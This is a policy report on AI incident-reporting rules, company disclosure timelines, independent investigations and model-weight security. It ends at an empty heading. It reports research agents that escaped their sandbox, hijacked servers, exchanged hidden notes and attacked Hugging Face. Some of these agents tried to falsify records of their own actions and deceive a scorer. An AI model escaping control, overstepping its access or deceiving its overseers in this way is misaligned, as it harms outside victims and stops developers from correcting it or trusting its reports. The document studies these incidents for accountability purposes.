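The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has this risk. Article 55 requires these providers to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. According to Standard Intelligence's compliance guide, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

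The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A developer that signs the code has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for "a serious cybersecurity breach", 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must identify the victim, describe the chain of events and analyze the causes, which is far more than the American states require.

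The five-day category explicitly includes cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, whether by an outsider or by the model itself, even if nobody is injured. If someone stole a leading model's weights and nobody was hurt, the company would therefore have to report it in the EU but not in California. A company that has not signed the code is less clearly required to report, because the act's own list of harms doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. It could argue that the theft had not yet seriously harmed anyone or anything.

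The duties under the EU AI Act began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). WSGR Data Advisor (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York. The AI Office treats the reports as confidential.

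### Personal data and listed companies

Older laws not written for AI may also require disclosure. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must tell the regulator about a personal-data breach within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. California also requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* contrasted that requirement with SB 53, under which the state may learn of an incident without the public finding out.

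Under a rule the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, a company listed in the United States must publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The rule covers incidents that endanger the company's own systems or information, so a model's attack on somebody else would count only if it also endangered the developer's systems or information.

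Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia are publicly listed. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has issued a prospectus. OpenAI was not publicly listed when its models attacked Hugging Face.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Maximum penalty | What the public sees |
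|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | $1 million per violation | Yearly summary without company names |
| New York, RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 if life is at imminent risk | $1 million, then $3 million | Yearly summary without company names, from 2028 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours, or 24 if life is at imminent risk | $1 million, then $3 million | Yearly summary without company names, by 2029, and redacted audits |
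| EU AI Act and code | AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Nothing by default |
| GDPR | Data protection regulator | 72 hours | €10 million or 2% of turnover | Notice to the people affected, if the risk is high |
| SEC rule | Investors and the public | Four business days after finding the incident material | No single fixed amount | The filing itself |

### Three incidents under these rules

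The table below applies each rule to the 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's staff forum, the hobbyists' use of Claude Mythos in April 2026, and the attack on Hugging Face. It shows separately whether the rule fits the facts and whether the rule applied to the company at the time.

| Incident | Rule | Would it apply to these facts? | Was it in force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | State AI laws | No: no access to weights and no injury | No |
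| OpenAI forum, 2023 | EU AI Act and code | No: no model was involved | No |
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | GDPR | Probably not: the hacker reportedly took no customer data | Yes |
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | SEC rule | Only if material | No, and OpenAI was not listed |
| Mythos access, April 2026 | State AI laws | No: outsiders used the model without obtaining its weights, and nobody was hurt | Only in California |
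| Mythos access, April 2026 | EU AI Act and code | Doubtful | Yes, but not yet enforceable |
| Mythos access, April 2026 | GDPR | Probably not: no sign of exposed personal data | Yes |
| Mythos access, April 2026 | SEC rule | Only if material | Yes, but Anthropic was not yet listed |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | State AI laws | Disputed: California says no | Only in California |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | EU AI Act and code | Yes, at least under the code | Yes, but not yet enforceable |
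| Hugging Face, July 2026 | GDPR | Possibly, but the duty would fall on Hugging Face | Yes |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | SEC rule | Probably, if material | Yes, but OpenAI was not listed |

Today's AI laws would not have required OpenAI to disclose the forum intrusion, even if they had been in force in 2023. They mainly cover what models do and what happens to their weights, but the hacker took staff discussions. A listed company would have had to assess whether the theft mattered to investors.

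The Mythos case is harder to classify under the EU code, which defines theft of weights to include unauthorised access to weights or "associated assets" in secure storage. The hobbyists sent requests to a model that Anthropic was running, and apparently took nothing from storage. A regulator might still call this a serious breach, since Anthropic had restricted Mythos to keep outsiders from misusing it.

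A publicly traded developer in OpenAI's position in July would probably have had to tell the public about the Hugging Face attack. The agents also gained control of some of OpenAI's own research computers, and the company later described significant costs and delays to its research. The SEC rule, which is meant to protect investors, is the only one in the table that would have required disclosure directly to the public.

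### California's threshold

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, also said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. The office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law was not meant to cover every security incident at an AI company.

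Arnold and Llerena (2026) had already examined the question for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They ruled out the three categories that require actual harm, which left deception. They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, but no public evidence showed whether the models had tried to hide their actions. They found it arguable that the attack happened outside a test designed to elicit deception, because OpenAI was testing hacking on set tasks and had not planned for an attack on a real company. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation, but the law's text supports Arnold and Llerena, since it excludes only tests meant to elicit the deception itself.

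They considered the last condition the hardest to meet. Any improvement in a model's hacking ability might add to catastrophic risk, but an attack with no injuries and limited financial damage fell far short of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss.

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, and Snow spoke in early August. On 26 August, OpenAI and the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had tried to falsify records of their own actions and deceive the test's scorer, which makes the case for deception much stronger. The agents had also carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, two of the three kinds of conduct that SB 53 associates with catastrophe. The remaining dispute is whether the attack demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophic harm. A reasonable official could still say no, but the answer is less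 obvious than it was at the hearing.

Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that a developer must know too much before it has to report. Investigators usually can't tell at first whether a model was deceptive or what its behaviour implies about future risk, and an incident report is supposed to help them find out.

On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found that someone had taken unauthorised control of the server connecting the test to the internet. If the law had covered a model's escape from its sandbox, and this discovery had given OpenAI reason to believe one had occurred, a 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 8 July, before the agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. California's 15-day deadline would have allowed a report as late as 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Even an early report would have helped only if somebody at the state office had understood it and persuaded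 OpenAI to keep the test switched off.

### The EU rules in practice

European officials heard about the July incidents before the public. Foo (2026) quoted Commission officials as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them privately. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents were responsible and announced it the next day, so its notice met the code's five-day deadline. Anthropic had identified its three incidents by 24 July and published them on 30 July. Its deadline was 29 July, so the officials' statement doesn't establish whether Anthropic met it.

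Two later cases suggest that companies don't always know, or agree, when to file a report. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had reported the incident but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Fortune (2026) noted that no American law required OpenAI to disclose it. OpenAI had not filed a formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* added that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

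In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. A regulator that can demand answers and fine a company for withholding them depends less on how much the first report contains.

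The act's weak point may be its scope. In *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews asked whether the act covers models that escape from testing, and MLex (2026) reported that some lawmakers and lawyers wanted to know whether it needed updating to cover them. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concluded that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. About 5 per cent of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already buy. This could matter because, if the act doesn't reach models before release, it might not have covered the same attack by the unreleased research model alone.

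### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents and strengthen security throughout development. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI proposed defining such incidents as conduct that could "bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

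This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, which had just embarrassed OpenAI. It would not cover the forum intrusion, the Mythos access or the theft of OpenAI's own weights, because the developer is the victim in those cases. It therefore leaves out most of the other security failures that OpenAI could suffer. Arnold and Llerena's broader proposal would make theft of weights and loss of control reportable even without harm, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards.

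Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI welcomed OpenAI's request because many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before release. He also found it "a little funny" that OpenAI now claimed to support SB 53. The company had opposed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, and backed SB 53 only after the governor signed it.

Some critics suspected a commercial motive behind OpenAI's request for more regulation. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quoted Darren Kimura, who heads a company that sells AI control systems. Kimura argued that the extra cost could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals, but added that the protections might still be necessary. A year earlier, OpenAI had told the governor that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young companies often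 could not.

The objection is weaker than it sounds if SB 53 keeps its present limits. Few start-ups can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, and only companies with revenue above $500 million face penalties. The objection would become serious if California applied the monitoring rules to smaller models or companies. Monitoring is also expensive for a company just over the threshold, whereas a short incident report costs almost nothing, so the state could expand reporting requirements without imposing all of OpenAI's other proposals.

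California's SB 1047 would have required developers to report AI safety incidents and submit to outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Newsom's office now says SB 53 was meant to be updated as threats change.

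### A pact between companies

On 4 September Wiener and the lawmakers behind the New York and Illinois acts, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, asked the leading companies to agree on a safety pact. Under this "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework, the companies would negotiate shared limits on development and let independent third parties verify them. They explained that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026).

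A pact could start sooner than a law and apply in every country where its members work. Outside verifiers might also notice incidents that a company had missed or preferred not to report. But a company could refuse to join, or could leave when the limits became a burden, and no regulator could fine it. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web doubted that xAI would ever slow down voluntarily. The lawmakers themselves said that the pact should not replace legislation.

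### Bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least strict of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government to approve an advanced model before release. That would protect customers, but approval at release would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the hacking.

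The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is better suited to the July attack. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might have seen the warnings that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so a victim would have a claim even if the company had no duty to report. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

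Supporters of federal rules, such as Representative Ro Khanna, argue that AI safety is a national problem and that states are the wrong place to regulate it. Arnold and Llerena make the related point that state agencies often lack the staff and authority to deal with threats to national security. The case for continuing with state laws is mainly practical, because Congress had not passed any comprehensive AI law by the time of the attack. The Next Web described Congress as deadlocked.

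### Investigations after the attack

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the attack even though the state had decided that OpenAI did not need to report it. Members of Congress also demanded records from OpenAI, "to little avail", according to Mission Local.

An attorney general can investigate questions that OpenAI kept out of the outside study by METR and Redwood Research. The two groups had agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it responded, so their report includes little about why managers let the test continue.

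Investigations are slow, though, and usually begin only after an incident becomes public. They may also discourage openness. Arnold and Llerena warned that as long as reporting remains mostly voluntary, companies that share information will face more scrutiny than those that stay silent. A wider duty to report would reduce that disadvantage, because companies that stayed silent would risk a penalty.

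## 2023 to 2026: how fast and how fully the companies disclosed

Few laws required the companies to tell the public anything, so they mostly decided when and how much to disclose. The table below compares seven incidents. In four of them, someone outside the AI company noticed first: a supplier, a journalist, a victim and a team of researchers.

| Incident | When it began | When the AI company learned of it | Who noticed first | When those affected heard | When the public heard | Outside check |
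|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff forum | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | Not reported | Staff and board, April 2023 | July 2024, from the New York Times | None reported |
| Mixpanel | Early November 2025 | Received the data on 25 November | Mixpanel, 8 or 9 November | About 26 November | 26 November 2025 | None reported |
| Mythos access | 7 April 2026 | By 21 April | A Bloomberg journalist | No affected customers known | 21 April, from Bloomberg | Bloomberg saw screenshots and a demonstration |
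| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | Alert on 19 July, link found on 20 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research, on part of it |
| Anthropic's three testing incidents | April 2026 onwards | 24 July | Anthropic | From 27 July | 30 July | METR review agreed |
| Hacktron | 25 July 2026 | 25 July | Hacktron | OpenAI, 25 July | 13 September, from Hacktron | OpenAI accepted the report |
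| Philadelphia tip | 18 July 2026 | By 7 October | Anthropic | Police, 7 October | 9 October | Police confirmed receiving it |

### Two ways to measure the delay

The disclosure lag is the time from an incident, or from its discovery, to its announcement to the public.

| Incident | From the event | From discovery |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff forum | 15 to 18 months | About 15 months |
| Mixpanel | About 18 days | 17 or 18 days, but one day after OpenAI received the data |
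| Mythos access | 14 days | Unknown |
| Attack on Hugging Face, announced by Hugging Face | 5 days | About 3 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face, announced by OpenAI | 10 days | 2 days |
| Anthropic's three testing incidents | 91 to 120 days for the earliest | 6 days |
| Hacktron | 50 days | 50 days |
| Philadelphia tip | 83 days | At least 2 days |

The lag from event to disclosure includes the time a company takes to notice an incident, while the lag from discovery to disclosure mainly reflects how quickly it decides to speak. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents within a week of discovering them, but Anthropic's earliest incident was at least three months old by then. Nearly all of the difference between the two companies' lags from the event is detection time. OpenAI's agents set off an alarm eight days after breaking into Hugging Face, whereas nobody at Anthropic looked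 for break-ins in its test records until July.

The lag from discovery to disclosure can't be used alone, because a company that never searches its records discovers nothing and so never has a long lag. The lag from the event can't be used alone either, because it makes a company look bad for finding an old incident and admitting it. For example, Anthropic's fourth testing incident dated from January and came to light in August. Reporting it made the company's record look slower, although nobody would have known about the incident otherwise.

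The date of discovery also depends on how much a company must understand before it counts as knowing about an incident. OpenAI announced the attack two days after its alert of 19 July. That was 16 days after staff found that someone had taken over Artifactory (the server connecting its tests to the internet), 24 days after an earlier alert about the same test, and 56 days after a team saw agents reaching the internet in late May. It was 70 days after an agent left the first note for other agents, on 12 May.

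The 70-day figure may mislead, because the first note only asked for a missing file and OpenAI could hardly have announced an attack that hadn't happened yet. But outsiders were involved before July. OpenAI's investigation found that on 13 May an agent had used a login key that a Hugging Face user had accidentally exposed. On 26 May other agents used six such keys and set up a small program on Hugging Face to pass their traffic to the internet. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, but the owners of the keys might still have wanted to be told in May.

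The most important delay for a victim is the time before someone tells them about the incident. Hugging Face had already locked the agents out when OpenAI contacted it. The first organisation that Claude entered had been exposed for at least 88 days when Anthropic began making contact.

A longer delay can also be useful. Hacktron's 50-day delay may have protected other companies that used the same flawed component, and OpenAI had already repaired its own login system.

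### What the first announcements left out

Early announcements are usually incomplete. Hugging Face published its notice while still investigating whether the intruder had reached customers' data, and promised to contact anyone affected. The notice was enough for other companies to start checking their own systems, and it prompted OpenAI to ask whether its data was safe.

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July named the culprit but omitted much of the history. OpenAI wrote that its "security team discovered this anomalous activity internally", which was true of the 19 July alert, but did not mention the warnings that staff had received in May, June and early July. A conference talk on 5 August revealed the message board and the earlier break-ins to Artifactory. The technical report of 26 August, published 36 days after the announcement, gave more detail about the missed alerts.

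Some of the missing information came out because people asked for it. On 24 July Fortune reported that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called for "far more details". John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, wanted a detailed transcript. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research posted 13 points for OpenAI to address. Days later, he was one of the three outsiders OpenAI let investigate.

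OpenAI's final report still had gaps. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that it did not include the instructions OpenAI gave the agents and found it less technical than Hugging Face's account, which included lines of code and evidence from the company's systems. OpenAI's report also left out the agents' messages that its staff had shown at the conference. The missing code seems the least important gap, since Hugging Face had published its own. The instructions matter more, because outsiders need them to judge how far the agents departed from what they were told.

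OpenAI also withheld the name of another affected company, which it called "Organization 1". Agents had used a customer's account there to store files, but OpenAI found no wider effect on the company. Withholding the name may protect a victim that did nothing wrong, but it also prevents outsiders from comparing OpenAI's version of events with the company's.

The report's largest omission is that it says little about why staff let the test continue on 27 June or why they restarted it on 7 July. OpenAI wrote that the report focused on technical lessons and that the company was still reviewing how it responds to warnings from training and tests.

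Anthropic's first account gave dates and the number of records searched, but the company later had to correct its explanation of the models' behaviour.

### Six days inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face attack more closely than outsiders examined any other incident in the table. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They interviewed nine researchers in some depth. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

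The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI provided about 285 records of agents' work, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators questioned how OpenAI had assembled the set and whether it was complete. On the third visit they received 1,196 records, some of them duplicates, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. If the study had ended after two days, it would have relied on a much smaller sample chosen by the company under investigation.

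The larger set also let the investigators test for missing material. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that they had just over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

OpenAI chose the period the study covered, 26 June to 13 July. It said agents first gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June and made their last meaningful attack on Hugging Face on 13 July. These dates make sense for a study of one attack, but they exclude the notes in May and the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own research computers on 19 July. Nearly all the records the investigators reviewed dated from 7 July or later.

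The two sides also agreed on seven questions for the study, including which models took part, what the agents were thinking and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed. The study did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. It also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or response. OpenAI's own report contained little about its managers' decisions either, so the least outside scrutiny went to the failures that were easiest to avoid.

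OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published study, except a general description of the study's scope and terms. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the published study to 30. The investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. Wijk and colleagues stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cases they identified.

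The investigators were more worried about their own methods. The records were so long that much of the reading was done by AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case it described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they could not rule it out.

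They praised OpenAI's staff for sharing data and called the exercise "an excellent precedent". In a footnote, they added that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction. They stood by their findings. More time on site would not solve this problem, because investigators who need a company's invitation have a reason to avoid offending it.

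Other checks were less independent. OpenAI said that the security company CrowdStrike had helped validate key findings, but OpenAI had retained CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers. Hugging Face's account relies on other evidence, so it would not necessarily contain the same errors or omissions as OpenAI's records. Schneier quotes Hugging Face as saying that it reconstructed the attack partly from logs the agents had left on a computer outside both companies, then compared those logs with its own records.

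### What METR wants instead

In late July METR called for companies to log serious misbehaviour by AI agents and to have independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access METR considers necessary: running the models involved, reading complete records, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, investigators could also retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

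At OpenAI, the investigators could interview staff and read most of the relevant records, but they could not run the research model that carried out most of the attack or search its training data. OpenAI had blocked access to the model after the attack and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution against another break-in, but it prevented the experiments most likely to show why the first one happened. A compromise might be to let investigators run such a model on isolated computers under close supervision.

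Anthropic has offered METR something closer to this for its own incidents. In July Anthropic said the planned review would give METR all the transcripts and let it run the relevant models. METR could then repeat Anthropic's experiments and try others.

The right to redact may matter less than how a company uses it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) said that Anthropic could have blocked the whole review but removed nothing. The reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so there was little to remove. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more confidential material, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

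Incident investigators face the same trade-off, although neither review concerned a break-in. Deeper access gives them better evidence, but the company has a commercial reason to keep more of it secret. The agreement for the October assessment let METR say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that some evidence is missing, although they still can't check it.

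### Where companies can share incidents voluntarily

Companies can also warn each other in private. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and in March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. OpenAI used the Forum to share what it had learned about distillation. Private sharing lets companies exchange details that would help attackers if published. But outsiders can't see what members report or leave out, and a victim that isn't a member may not be told anything.

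Governments offer similar channels. In January 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a guide to voluntarily sharing information about AI-related attacks and flaws. Banks and electricity companies already exchange warnings through industry bodies called information sharing and analysis centres, and the White House's AI Action Plan proposed one for AI in July 2025. These bodies mainly help members defend against attackers. They suit an intrusion like the one at Mixpanel better than a case where a member's own model attacked somebody else, because the company would then be reporting its own fault.

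In July 2026 public disclosure seems to have done much to alert other organisations, since OpenAI's announcement led to Anthropic's search and then to Irregular's warnings to its other customers. A confidential notice to OpenAI's competitors might have had the same effect, but it would not have reached the many smaller organisations that also test AI agents.

Anyone can search the public incident databases, but most of what they hold has already appeared elsewhere. The AI Incident Database, which a non-profit organisation runs, relies mainly on news reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to find and summarise press coverage. A typical OECD entry, *Claude Code AI Sandbox Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Developer Data* (2026), describes flaws in Anthropic's programming tool that could have exposed users' passwords and code for more than five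 months, and says that Anthropic repaired them without telling the public. The security researcher Aonan Guan found the flaws and the press covered them. If Guan had said nothing, the monitor would probably have no record of them.

Such entries are also weak evidence. The OECD warns that they don't represent its official views, and an AI-written summary can repeat a journalist's mistake or add a new one. The entries rarely contain what a security team would need to prevent a similar incident, such as when the company first received a warning and what it did next.

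METR's collection contains information that the press didn't have. For a report in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models and to confidential information. The report documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' wishes. METR (2026) scores incidents on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its limits and how much it tried to hide this. The scores help researchers compare how models behave, but they don't measure the harm to victims or how quickly the company responded. The collection also doesn't cover intrusions by people.

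### Other developers

Google and Meta have published less than OpenAI and Anthropic about their testing incidents. Both confirmed break-ins that journalists had reported. Their participation in METR's May report suggests they are more willing to share such information with a chosen evaluator than to announce it themselves.

xAI is not among the companies that The Decoder names as METR's partners in that report or in its earlier trial assessments. It has disclosed at least one security failure quickly. In May 2025 it announced, within about two days, that someone had changed the instructions of its Grok chatbot without authorisation. But it doesn't appear to have published a search of its test records like Anthropic's.

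The leading Chinese developers don't appear to have done so either. The security company Wiz publicly disclosed DeepSeek's exposed database. These developers may have had few testing incidents or reported them privately to their government. Outsiders can't tell, so a lack of reports isn't evidence of good security.

### Why the number of reported incidents is a poor ranking

The number of incidents the public hears about depends on how many happen, how many anyone notices, and how many of those become public. Suppose one company has ten incidents in a year, finds eight and publishes them all. A second has 40, finds four and publishes two. The first company appears to have had four times as many incidents as the second, although it had a quarter as many.

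Similarly, Anthropic had announced no break-ins by its models during Irregular's tests before its search in July 2026, and had announced four by September. All four had happened before the search began, so the increase in announcements came from the search. If customers and journalists treat each announcement as a sign of worse security, companies will have less reason to search.

A company that runs ten times as many tests also gives its models ten times as many chances to do harm. Rates are therefore fairer than totals, but they can still be misleading. Models entered outside systems in about 0.004 per cent of the test runs that Anthropic first reviewed, while agents went beyond their limits in about 8 per cent of the UK AI Security Institute's runs. But the institute counted a broader range of actions, including failed attempts, and all of its agents had internet access, which some of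 Anthropic's may not have had. A fair comparison would need companies to run the same tests under the same conditions, count the same actions and let outsiders check the records.

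## May 2024 to December 2026: how well the companies can protect their models

RAND's five-level scale, published in May 2024, is the usual measure of how well a company protects its model weights. It rates defences by the most capable attacker they should stop, which the number of reported incidents can't show. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third level. Defences at that level should keep out most criminals, but not a capable state's hackers.

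### RAND's five levels

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 specialists, including security staff at frontier developers and government experts. It sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources, then described the level of defence needed against each. Every level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
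| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for access to weights, software that lets staff use a model without copying it |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers, who can run over 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
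| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A network with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone |

RAND offered these measures as advice, not as a standard for certifying companies. It considered level 5 impossible to reach in 2024 because some of the necessary equipment did not exist and companies would probably need help from national security agencies.

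Limiting how fast data can leave slows theft because model weights are so large. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy a two-terabyte model in under half an hour. At one megabyte per second, copying it would take 23 days, which gives the security team far more time to notice. Some of the specialists thought this measure extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it would fail to stop thieves and would obstruct legitimate work.

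RAND also wanted two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 4 chance of getting past any single layer. If the layers are independent, the chance of getting past all of them is 1 in 16 with two layers, 1 in 256 with four and about 1 in 65,000 with eight. A corrupt administrator who controls several layers would remove much of that benefit.

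### The routes to the weights

RAND's 38 routes of attack fall into nine groups. Four are familiar from ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing logins, breaking the system that controls access, and going around the main defences, for instance by finding a less secure copy of the weights. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, including distillation. The other four are eavesdropping and similar ways of reaching isolated data; physical entry, including armed break-ins and military takeover; attacks through suppliers; and pressure on people, such as bribery or extortion.

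Attackers had already used most of these routes against real organisations. RAND judged eight of them feasible only for the two most capable groups of attacker, so a company that plans only for criminals may never have considered those eight. Spending more on one kind of defence doesn't make up for neglecting another, because even excellent software security would not stop an employee with permission to copy the weights from selling them.

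The measures for the upper levels are informed guesses about what would work. The specialists largely agreed on what levels 1 and 2 require, but much less on levels 4 and 5. Some believed the level 3 measures would stop everyone, while others believed nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND thought its estimates might be too optimistic because the public never learns of most advanced attacks.

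### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic later described it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safety and security measures.

By October 2024, when version 2.0 took effect, the policy had a security standard called ASL-3 for more dangerous models. Anthropic (2026) says its plans at that time included requiring several people to approve access to weights, planting fake weights to expose intruders, and searching its premises for surveillance equipment. Most of the measures it lists have close equivalents in RAND's level 3.

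On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders, and any insider working for or under pressure from a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but RAND's level 3 is meant to stop insiders as well as criminals. ASL-3 is therefore roughly RAND's level 3 without protection against the most capable insiders, and the size of that gap depends on whom Anthropic counts as sophisticated.

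A larger change came on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic had previously committed to pausing development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now argued that some of its commitments made sense only if other companies matched them, because it might otherwise fall behind, which it thought would be bad for safety.

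The new version kept the ASL-3 measures. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it also recommended that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and named RAND's level 4. Anthropic now wanted every company to have protection against states, but did not promise to achieve it alone. This probably describes more realistically what Anthropic would do under competition, but it gives outsiders fewer commitments to hold the company to.

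Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it could still pause when the policy did not require it to. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic.

### What OpenAI and Google promised

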